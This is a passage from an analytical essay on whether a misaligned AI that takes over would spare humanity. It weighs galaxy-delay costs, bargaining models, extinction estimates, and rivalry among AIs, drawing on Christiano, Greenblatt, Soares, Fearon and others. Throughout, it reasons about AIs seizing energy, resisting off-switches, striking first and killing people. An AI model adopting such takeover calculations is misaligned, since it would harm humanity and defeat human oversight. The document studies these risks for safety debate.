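Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. In *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo and Leo get a similar result from a much rougher argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so they don't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

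The table shows the calculated cost of different delays. The last column applies the same shares to Arnault's $170 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5×10^-13 | 0.01 | 8 cents |
| One month | 1.5×10^-11 | 0.3 | $2.60 |
| One year | 1.8×10^-10 | 3 | $31 |
| Ten years | 1.8×10^-9 | 30 | $310 |

An AI with slower spacecraft would lose nearly the same share of the galaxies it could reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies and would lose one about every 300 years. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps speeding up, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

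How long would sparing people delay an AI? Christiano guesses "more like a month than a year", and thinks that the faster takeoff Yudkowsky and Soares expect would make it hours or days. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt says probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither shows a calculation, but a simple one explains why the guesses differ. If an AI gives up part of its industry to protect people, it loses the time needed to grow that part back:

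delay = doubling time × number of doublings lost

If the AI left Earth alone and restarted in space with a thousandth of the equipment it could have had, that would set its industry back by about ten doublings. The delay would be a month if its industry doubled every three days, or ten years if it doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect of robot factories. At the present growth rate of data centres' electricity use, the delay would be 44 years.

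Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. The ten-year delay would lose the AI almost two billionths of them, and the 44-year delay about eight. His figure therefore depends on very fast growth, but even with slow growth, an AI willing to wait would lose less than one part in 100 million.

### How little concern would be enough?

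In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano asked him to put numbers on his argument. Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference about people would matter more than the resources. An AI would keep us alive if it slightly preferred to, but it might kill us if it had a slight preference for our deaths.

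A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole world. Christiano notes that people willingly spend much more than that on protecting the environment, and even on treating fictional characters well. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could believe that the chance of this is 50 percent, but not that it is as low as 10 percent.

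The weight an AI would need to put on human survival follows from the cost of waiting. Let w be the value it places on people's survival, as a share of the value of everything else it expects to get. Let D be the delay in years and r the share of value it loses for each year of delay. For small losses, it spares people if:

w > r × D

A perfectly patient AI loses only galaxies, so r is 1.8×10^-10. An impatient AI also loses value because everything it wants arrives later, so we add its discount rate to r. The table gives the calculated minimum weight.

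| Discount rate | One-day delay | One-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5×10^-13 | 1.5×10^-11 | 1.8×10^-10 |
| One in a million a year | 2.7×10^-9 | 8.3×10^-8 | 10^-6 |
| 1 percent a year | 2.7×10^-5 | 8.3×10^-4 | 1 percent |

To accept a month's delay to spare us, an AI with a discount rate of 1 percent would have to care about us roughly 55 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would. The less patient AI would put almost no value on distant galaxies, which it couldn't reach for millions of years, but it would mind waiting a month for its first star. An AI patient enough to want the Sun's energy for the distant future would lose little by sparing us.

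Greenblatt recognises that an AI's slight concern for people could fail to save them if the AI were impatient. He adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about what it could do afterwards and would be more willing to accept a deal.

These weights are shares, and an AI might not value people that way. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it controls as a gain of 1,000. It would delay its industry by less than half an hour to keep everyone alive (arithmetic). Killing all eight billion people would be as bad, by its count, as losing eight million stars. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10^21 to 10^23, and at the lower figure a year's delay loses about 1.8×10^11 of them. The example comes from a reader of Greenblatt's notes, who thought such an AI would slow its industry to keep people alive.

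If the same AI could never leave the solar system, it would spare Earth, because doing so would mean giving up only a sliver of the Sun's light, which is worth far less than eight million stars. A bigger universe is therefore more dangerous for people if the AI puts a fixed value on them, but safer if it sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them, because the same share is then a larger amount.

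People reason in both ways. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says that the relative loss from delay is what matters for humanity's own future, even though whole galaxies are moving out of reach. Greenblatt has defended the same approach for AIs, arguing that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would lack the scruple that stops people from doing this.

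Even a completely indifferent AI might have a practical reason to accept a month's delay to save people. Suppose it saw a one-in-a-billion chance that living people would turn out to be useful, perhaps for science, and would increase the value of its future by 2 percent. That chance would be worth slightly more than the lost month. An equally small chance that people would build a rival and reduce that value by 2 percent would cancel the benefit. Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from people to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the AI could keep the benefit and remove most of the risk.

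### Earth, shelters and uploads

An AI that wanted people to survive wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight. Greenblatt describes two ways it could keep people alive and give up fewer resources. It could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run the scans as computer programs, known as uploads. Nobody knows how to upload a person, or whether the upload would be conscious.

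How much the AI would give up under each option depends mainly on how long the option would delay its growth. To preserve Earth, an AI would have to keep its early industry from overheating the planet and do more of its growing in space. In discussion of his notes, Greenblatt put that delay at under three years and probably under one. To use shelters, the AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build them, then pause only while it moved people in, which he guessed would take less than a month. In the notes he suggests that uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, which corresponds to a delay of about two days (arithmetic). He later said uploads might take close to the same share as shelters, since the AI would have to gather everyone either way.

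The table compares these delays with the power each choice would need afterwards. The illustrative figures are 10,000 watts for each person in a shelter, including food, and 100 watts for each upload.

| Choice | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve Earth | One to three years | 2 to 5×10^-10 | 1.7×10^17 W | 4.5×10^-10 |
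| Shelters | One month | 1.5×10^-11 | 8×10^13 W | 2×10^-13 |
| Uploads | Two days | 10^-12 | 8×10^11 W | 2×10^-15 |

The Sun's power would hardly matter to an AI that expects to reach other galaxies. If it left people the whole Sun forever, it would give up at most one in 10^21 of the stars it could reach. Its main reason to take the Sun at once would be to launch its first probes sooner.

If the AI cared only that people stayed alive, it would choose shelters over Earth however much it cared, because shelters would keep people alive with fewer resources. To save the living planet, it would also have to value the forests and oceans, or people's wish to go on living among them, more than the extra resources this would take. For a patient AI, those amount to only about two to five parts in ten billion.

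Many people would see an upload as a copy made after their death. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection. An AI that defined survival more loosely could choose whichever option used the fewest resources and still count those people as having survived.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, but he states his guesses clearly enough for others to change them. For all of them, he assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs acting badly against their developers' intentions, have already taken nearly all power.

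He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from their own preferences or from others willing to pay them, such as aliens they expect to meet. He also considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the other would do. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient, they might be in an industrial race that none could afford to slow down in, or they might simply never get round to it. Together these give:

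0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Greenblatt rounds this to 70 percent, then raises it a little because the AIs might care a lot more than this or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
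|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4 percent | 8 percent chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent, if expansion hasn't killed everyone | 25 percent of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or about 22 percent if they are independent. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to around 50 percent of people.

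The result depends most on the first guess, an 85 percent chance that the AI has a small motive to spare people. Another reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 12.5 percent, small motives would save people from industrial expansion only about one time in ten. Nobody has data that could settle which estimate is closer.

In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered that to about 20 percent. He doesn't think the exact figure should affect what people do about AI, because people would lose control of their future in a takeover even if everyone survived.

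### Caring about the wrong thing

In reply to Christiano, Soares added a line at the top of his post to clarify that its claim covers only an AI that is truly indifferent. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved version of whatever it liked, which he wouldn't count as sparing us.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. A person who wants to protect nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give painkillers to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make some changes first, because its other preferences would affect what it thought worth preserving.

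Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine an AI with a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within an energy budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think very few of the ways an AI could care a little about people would lead to a good future.

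The examples show that the weights calculated above protect people only if the AI places them on the right thing. An AI could put a millionth of its total value on "humanity", over 60,000 times the minimum needed for a month's delay, and still replace everyone with happier copies.

They don't show how rare the right kind of caring is. We can't work out which reading of a wish an AI would learn by counting the ways to misread it, just as Thorstad couldn't work out what an agent would do by counting states. Christiano replied in a later exchange that anyone trying to help another species would notice if it hated the help, and would try something else. On his view, an AI would only have to notice that people don't want to die, not work out what they would want if they were perfectly wise.

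Soares said that exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction, instead of killing them. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, he still thought an AI's weak preferences about people would probably become distorted, and that people as they are now probably wouldn't be what it liked best. He also doubted that AIs would save copies of people to sell to aliens, and said most versions of that plan involve a step that most people would call death. He and Greenblatt agreed that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and that people might at best live on as something like zoo animals.

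### Would half of humanity survive?

Greenblatt's average of 50 percent includes many cases in which some people die and others live. In a 2026 response, John Clark Levin argued that such outcomes are unlikely. He reasoned that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would defeat them and have a reason to kill the survivors. To kill billions as a by-product and leave the rest alone, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind the deaths its industry caused.

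Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His own estimates, which include the possibility that no takeover happens, are:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29 percent |
| Superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people | 8 percent |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent | 63 percent |

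If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. This figure is calculated from the table, on the assumption that the first two rows are the takeovers and the middle row kills half of humanity on average.

The airliner comparison is weak evidence, since we can't infer an AI's preferences from the forces in a crash. The claim about resistance is more useful, because the galaxy calculation leaves out the effects of resistance. Gathering people into shelters might take a month if they cooperated and much longer if they fought. But a patient AI could take ten years and lose less than two billionths of what it could reach. Resistance would change its decision mainly if people could endanger its plans.

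Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would make such calculations. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some of that to persist in more capable systems. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment overturns its whole understanding of the world, and which then sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Such an AI might not spare people even if doing so required little sacrifice.

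## When does competition for energy lead to conflict rather than a settlement?

Even an indifferent AI might leave people some energy if they had something to trade for it, if a law could bind the AI, or if the AI would lose more by fighting them than the energy was worth (step 6). Nobody has bargained with a superintelligence, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and the history of wars between states.

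### The waste in fighting

Two sides that fight over a power station may both end up with less electricity than if they had shared it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because fighting destroys things both sides value, some division is nearly always better for both than a war. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the two sides didn't agree on a division, not just that they wanted the same thing or that the stronger one expected to win.

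Suppose people and an AI both want an energy supply, and the whole of it is worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI wins with probability p, and fighting costs the AI c_A and people c_B. Each side can expect:

AI: p − c_A

people: 1 − p − c_B

If an AI and people fought over a supply of energy and the winner took all of it, the AI would win with some probability p. Fighting would also lose the AI a share c_A of that energy and people a share c_B. Both sides therefore do better than war under any split that gives the AI a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. For example, if p is 0.9 and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, the AI can expect a share of 0.85 from war and people can expect 0.05. Fighting would waste the remaining 0.10, so both sides do better if they settle on a share for the AI between 0.85 and 0.95.

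The result assumes that both sides recognise there is one true probability of winning, that neither prefers a gamble to a certain share equal to the gamble's average, and that they can divide the prize. Energy meets the last condition better than most things people have fought over, because two sides can split it watt by watt, which they can't do with a throne.

### Bluffs and first strikes

The two sides may fail to settle because they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while people put theirs at 0.3. If each side subtracts 0.05 for its expected losses from fighting, the AI wants at least 0.85 of the energy and people want at least 0.25. Those shares add up to 1.10, so no split satisfies both.

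Two sides that disagree about their relative strength could, in principle, compare what they know and settle the disagreement. But each side gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a real advantage can destroy it. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Japanese couldn't explain how they planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's control software would have the same problem, because engineers would fix the flaw once they heard about it.

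The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that people and AIs would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. Researchers test AI systems on set tasks, but nobody knows how to turn the scores into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People who think of AI as a mere tool might also assume they were certain to win and never consider bargaining.

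A large advantage from striking first can rule out peace even when both sides agree on all the figures. Suppose the AI would win 90 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 60 percent if people first cut off its electricity. With the same costs as before, the AI expects 0.85 from attacking first and people expect 0.35. Those add up to 1.20, which is more than the whole, so under any split at least one side gains by attacking. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation doesn't stop them, because the loser doesn't survive. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

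### An AI that keeps getting stronger

A bargain also has to last. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on. Each year counts for 5 percent less than the one before, and fighting would cost each side 0.05 of the value of the whole future energy supply. If people fight now, they can expect:

1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65 of that value

If they wait, the AI will be able to demand 95 percent of the supply from next year. This year makes up 5 percent of the total value and all later years make up the other 95 percent. Even if the AI let people have everything this year, they would get only:

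0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10

People therefore do better by attacking early. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the AI 30 percent, since people would get 0.70 instead of 0.65 and the AI would get 0.30 instead of 0.25. But the AI cannot bind itself to keep that deal once it is strong enough to demand more. In Fearon's account, the weakening side fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

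More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the AI's chances of winning this year and afterwards, let δ be the weight of next year relative to this one, and let c be the cost of fighting to people as a share of the whole future supply. Fearon's condition for an early war then becomes:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)c

With the figures above, people would gain by attacking if the AI's chance of winning rose from 30 to 32 percent within a year. If its chance instead grew by 5 percent of its value each year, people would never gain by attacking, provided that the AI let them keep more than 90 percent of the supply in the meantime. Slow growth can therefore prevent a war, but the AI's chance would still reach 90 percent after about 23 years, and people would end up with the same small share (arithmetic).

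Goldstein expects AI systems to gain strength quickly and unevenly, as developers use more computing power, new abilities appear without warning and AIs help to improve themselves. He suggests capping their capabilities. He also points out that some deals would change who is stronger. For example, letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little harder to control, while accepting an off-switch would make the AI weaker.

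Energy has this property too, because an AI with a larger share can run more computers and demand a better deal next time. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism underlies early attacks on a growing rival, wars over first-strike advantages, and disputes over things that add to future strength. A cap on an AI's electricity would probably be easier to check than a cap on its intelligence, since large power stations and cooling systems are hard to hide. But AI is also becoming more energy-efficient, so an AI could do more and more computing under the same cap.

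### A share too small to live on

A split that is better than war by Fearon's calculation can still leave people too little energy to survive. In the first example, people get 5 to 15 percent of the prize. If the prize is the energy that humanity uses today, that is 125 to 375 watts per person, compared with about 2,500 now. That is probably too little to run modern farming and transport. If the prize is the sunlight that reaches Earth, most crops would fail. If it is the Sun's whole output, even 5 percent is about 110 million times the sunlight Earth receives (arithmetic).

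The need for a minimum breaks the assumption about gambling. Suppose people need 20 percent of the supply to survive, so that a smaller share is worthless to them. Accepting 15 percent would mean certain death, while fighting gives them a 10 percent chance of living. They will refuse anything below 20 percent, and the AI will refuse anything below 85 percent. In general, no settlement is possible if the share people need, m, is too large:

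m > 1 − p + c_A

The right-hand side is what the AI expects to lose by fighting, compared with getting everything unopposed. It counts both the AI's chance of defeat and its losses from the fighting itself. When the Sun's whole output is at stake, the sunlight that reaches Earth is 4.5×10^-10 of the total. People could keep that sunlight even with little chance of winning, as long as fighting them would make the AI lose more than half a billionth of what it wanted.

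However, they would have to keep that ability as the AI grew. Christiano thinks the AI could reduce the danger from people to one in a billion using few resources. If so, a little more protection would remove its reason to settle. Goldstein accepts that his analysis doesn't apply to AIs vastly stronger than people.

### What could people sell?

People who couldn't threaten an AI might still be able to work for it. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

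Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble 20 circuit boards or clean 10 solar panels, while a person can assemble one board or clean two panels. In the time it takes to clean one panel, the robot could make two boards, but the person could make only half a board. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person one board for each panel cleaned. The AI gives up one board instead of two, and the person gets a board for half an hour's work instead of an hour's.

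In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky accepts the principle that both sides gain by trading compared with not trading, if both go on existing. But he argues that it can't save us, because it doesn't show that people's work will be worth the energy they live on. After cars arrived, a horse's work was no longer always worth the hay needed to keep it alive. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but the settlers sometimes valued the land more than anything its owners would have sold them.

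In the panel example, a person cleans 16 panels in an eight-hour day. A robot could do that in 1.6 hours and, if it draws one kilowatt, would use 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which is the energy the person's work saves the AI. A solar farm on the 0.2 hectares of cropland that feed one person would produce about 550 kilowatt-hours a day. The AI would therefore gain more than 300 times as much energy from using the land as it would save from the person's work.

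That comparison counts only energy, as if robots cost nothing to build. If chips or robots were scarce, an hour of robot time would be worth far more than the electricity it used, and people could earn much more by doing work that freed robots for other tasks. Trade therefore protects people best while machines are scarce, which may be true only in the early years of an automated economy.

People could also live on income from what they own, such as a share in a power station, instead of working. They would receive that income only if an AI had a reason to pay them rather than take the power station.

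### Could contracts keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies already can, so that AIs have a reason to pay for what they use. They argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AIs have feelings that deserve protection.

They begin with a world without such rights, where people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

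Ordinary punishments wouldn't change this, because a misaligned AI already expects people to switch it off if they can. A promise not to switch it off wouldn't change this either, because the AI would have no reason to believe it.

Contracts would let the two sides make many small deals instead of one enormous one. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for a day's electricity, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

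That total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only if the sides are patient enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth at most:

3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if each trade is worth at least 99.94 percent as much as the one before, a discount of less than 0.06 percent. If the sides trade every day, they could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but if they trade once a year, the yearly discount would have to be less than 0.06 percent.

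The larger problem is that courts can't enforce a promise not to destroy them. Contracts keep the peace only while humans and AIs both expect to gain more from trade than from overthrowing the legal system. Even then, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AIs roughly as powerful as humans, and accept that much more powerful ones might need nothing from people.

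There is also evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less conflict between them. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade makes conflict less likely, but neither group in these cases could replace the other with machines, as an AI might be able to do with humans.

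### An AI that taxes people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers a harder case, in which the AI is indifferent to people, wants as many resources as it can get and may be far stronger than any government. His example is zinc, but the same reasoning applies to electricity. He gives the AI more power over people in each successive version of the case.

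| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can still punish the AI | Punish theft, if this costs less than putting up with it | Buys electricity if it expects punishment |
| Nobody can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals | Move to a rival's territory | Takes a moderate share, if it is patient |
| The AI has no rivals | Produce less if it takes too much | Taxes people, if it is patient |
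| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need to live, unless the AI pays first | Pays in advance, if it is willing to wait for delivery |

When the AI has no rivals, it can take everything now and get little afterwards, or take a moderate amount every year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it gets each year after that, and T the yearly tax. It prefers the tax if:

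δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if next year is worth at least two thirds as much to it as this year. Thompson expects an AI that can back itself up to be much more patient than that.

A patient AI has more reason to want the Sun, but here its patience makes it hold back. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted, in the hope that they will seek less power, might make a powerful one more likely to plunder.

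His result depends on people being worth more to the AI alive and working than gone. He assumes that after the AI takes everything, it gets less each year than the tax would have brought in. But it could also use the land and energy that people had been living on. If machines could produce u with them each year, then u replaces s. The table uses illustrative figures and keeps S at 100 and T at 40.

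| Yearly output if machines used the land and energy (u) | The AI taxes people if a year's delay reduces a benefit by no more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33 percent |
| 30 | 14 percent |
| 39 | 1.6 percent |
| 50 | It never does |

Once u exceeds the tax, greater patience is again bad for people, because a more patient AI gains more from replacing them. In the panel-cleaning example, the land is worth over 300 times as much as all of a person's work, and a tax could take only part of what the person earns.

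Payment in advance has the same weakness. Thompson assumes that an AI wouldn't rob people who produce only enough to live on. But even if those people had stored nothing worth stealing, they would still be living on land that could be used to power machines.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing people make. He suggests that people might pay it to pollute less, and would try harder to find a way to do so the more harm it did. But they would still need to have something it wanted.

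### Several AIs in a race

In Thompson's account, rival AIs help people by competing for them as producers. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, fears instead that AIs at war with one another would kill people by growing fast or seizing resources. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the AIs gain more from what people make or from taking the land and energy people use.

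In a race between AIs, the pressure to keep up could outweigh an AI's slight concern for people. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and each could keep Earth livable by waiting a month. If both wait, they stay equal, and each loses only about 1.5×10^-11 of the galaxies it could have reached. If only one waits, its rival becomes twice as large, and if they later divide everything in proportion to size, the one that waited gets a third instead of half.

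An AI that waits alone loses a sixth of everything, about ten billion times what it loses if both wait (arithmetic). If it cared very slightly about people, it might gladly sign an agreement to wait, but it wouldn't wait by itself.

Soares doubts that such struggles would last long, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If so, the winner could slow down afterwards. Christiano also worries about weaker AIs during the takeover. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill people because they had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.

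DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. For instance, two AIs might let each other inspect their programs, or simulate a war and accept the result. Such commitments could solve the problem of a growing rival, but the two sides might still disagree about their relative strength. As Baliga and Sjöström note in *Causes of War* (2024), no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

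Peace between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people either. Two AIs could peacefully divide all of Earth's sunlight between themselves. People would get a share only if at least one AI wanted them to have it, or if people could still disrupt the deal.

### Would an AI trust its own agents?

Gans argues that an AI may also restrain itself because it could not be sure of controlling the agents it would need. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips wants to seize more resources. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and, because its goal is to gain power, would take the paperclip maker's resources too. A superintelligent paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off.

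The AI would still switch on research agents, because they couldn't take anything from it by force. These agents wouldn't create a power-seeking AI either, because they would face the same problem if they tried.

An AI might avoid this problem by creating a specialist that hands over what it takes and then shuts down. Gans replies that the specialist could never be completely sure it had finished its job, so it might keep gathering power just in case. An AI could also avoid the problem if it could make itself more powerful without changing its goals. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that the danger returns if it is.

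An AI might also copy itself instead of building a specialist with a different goal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated, which is weak evidence that they shared an aim rather than feared one another. Even if every paperclip maker held back, a person could still build a power-seeking AI on purpose.

Gans concludes that AIs which hold back would have to get everything through voluntary trade, so their existence couldn't make people worse off. But a trade can hurt people who take no part in it. For example, selling farmland for solar panels can make food more expensive for everyone else.
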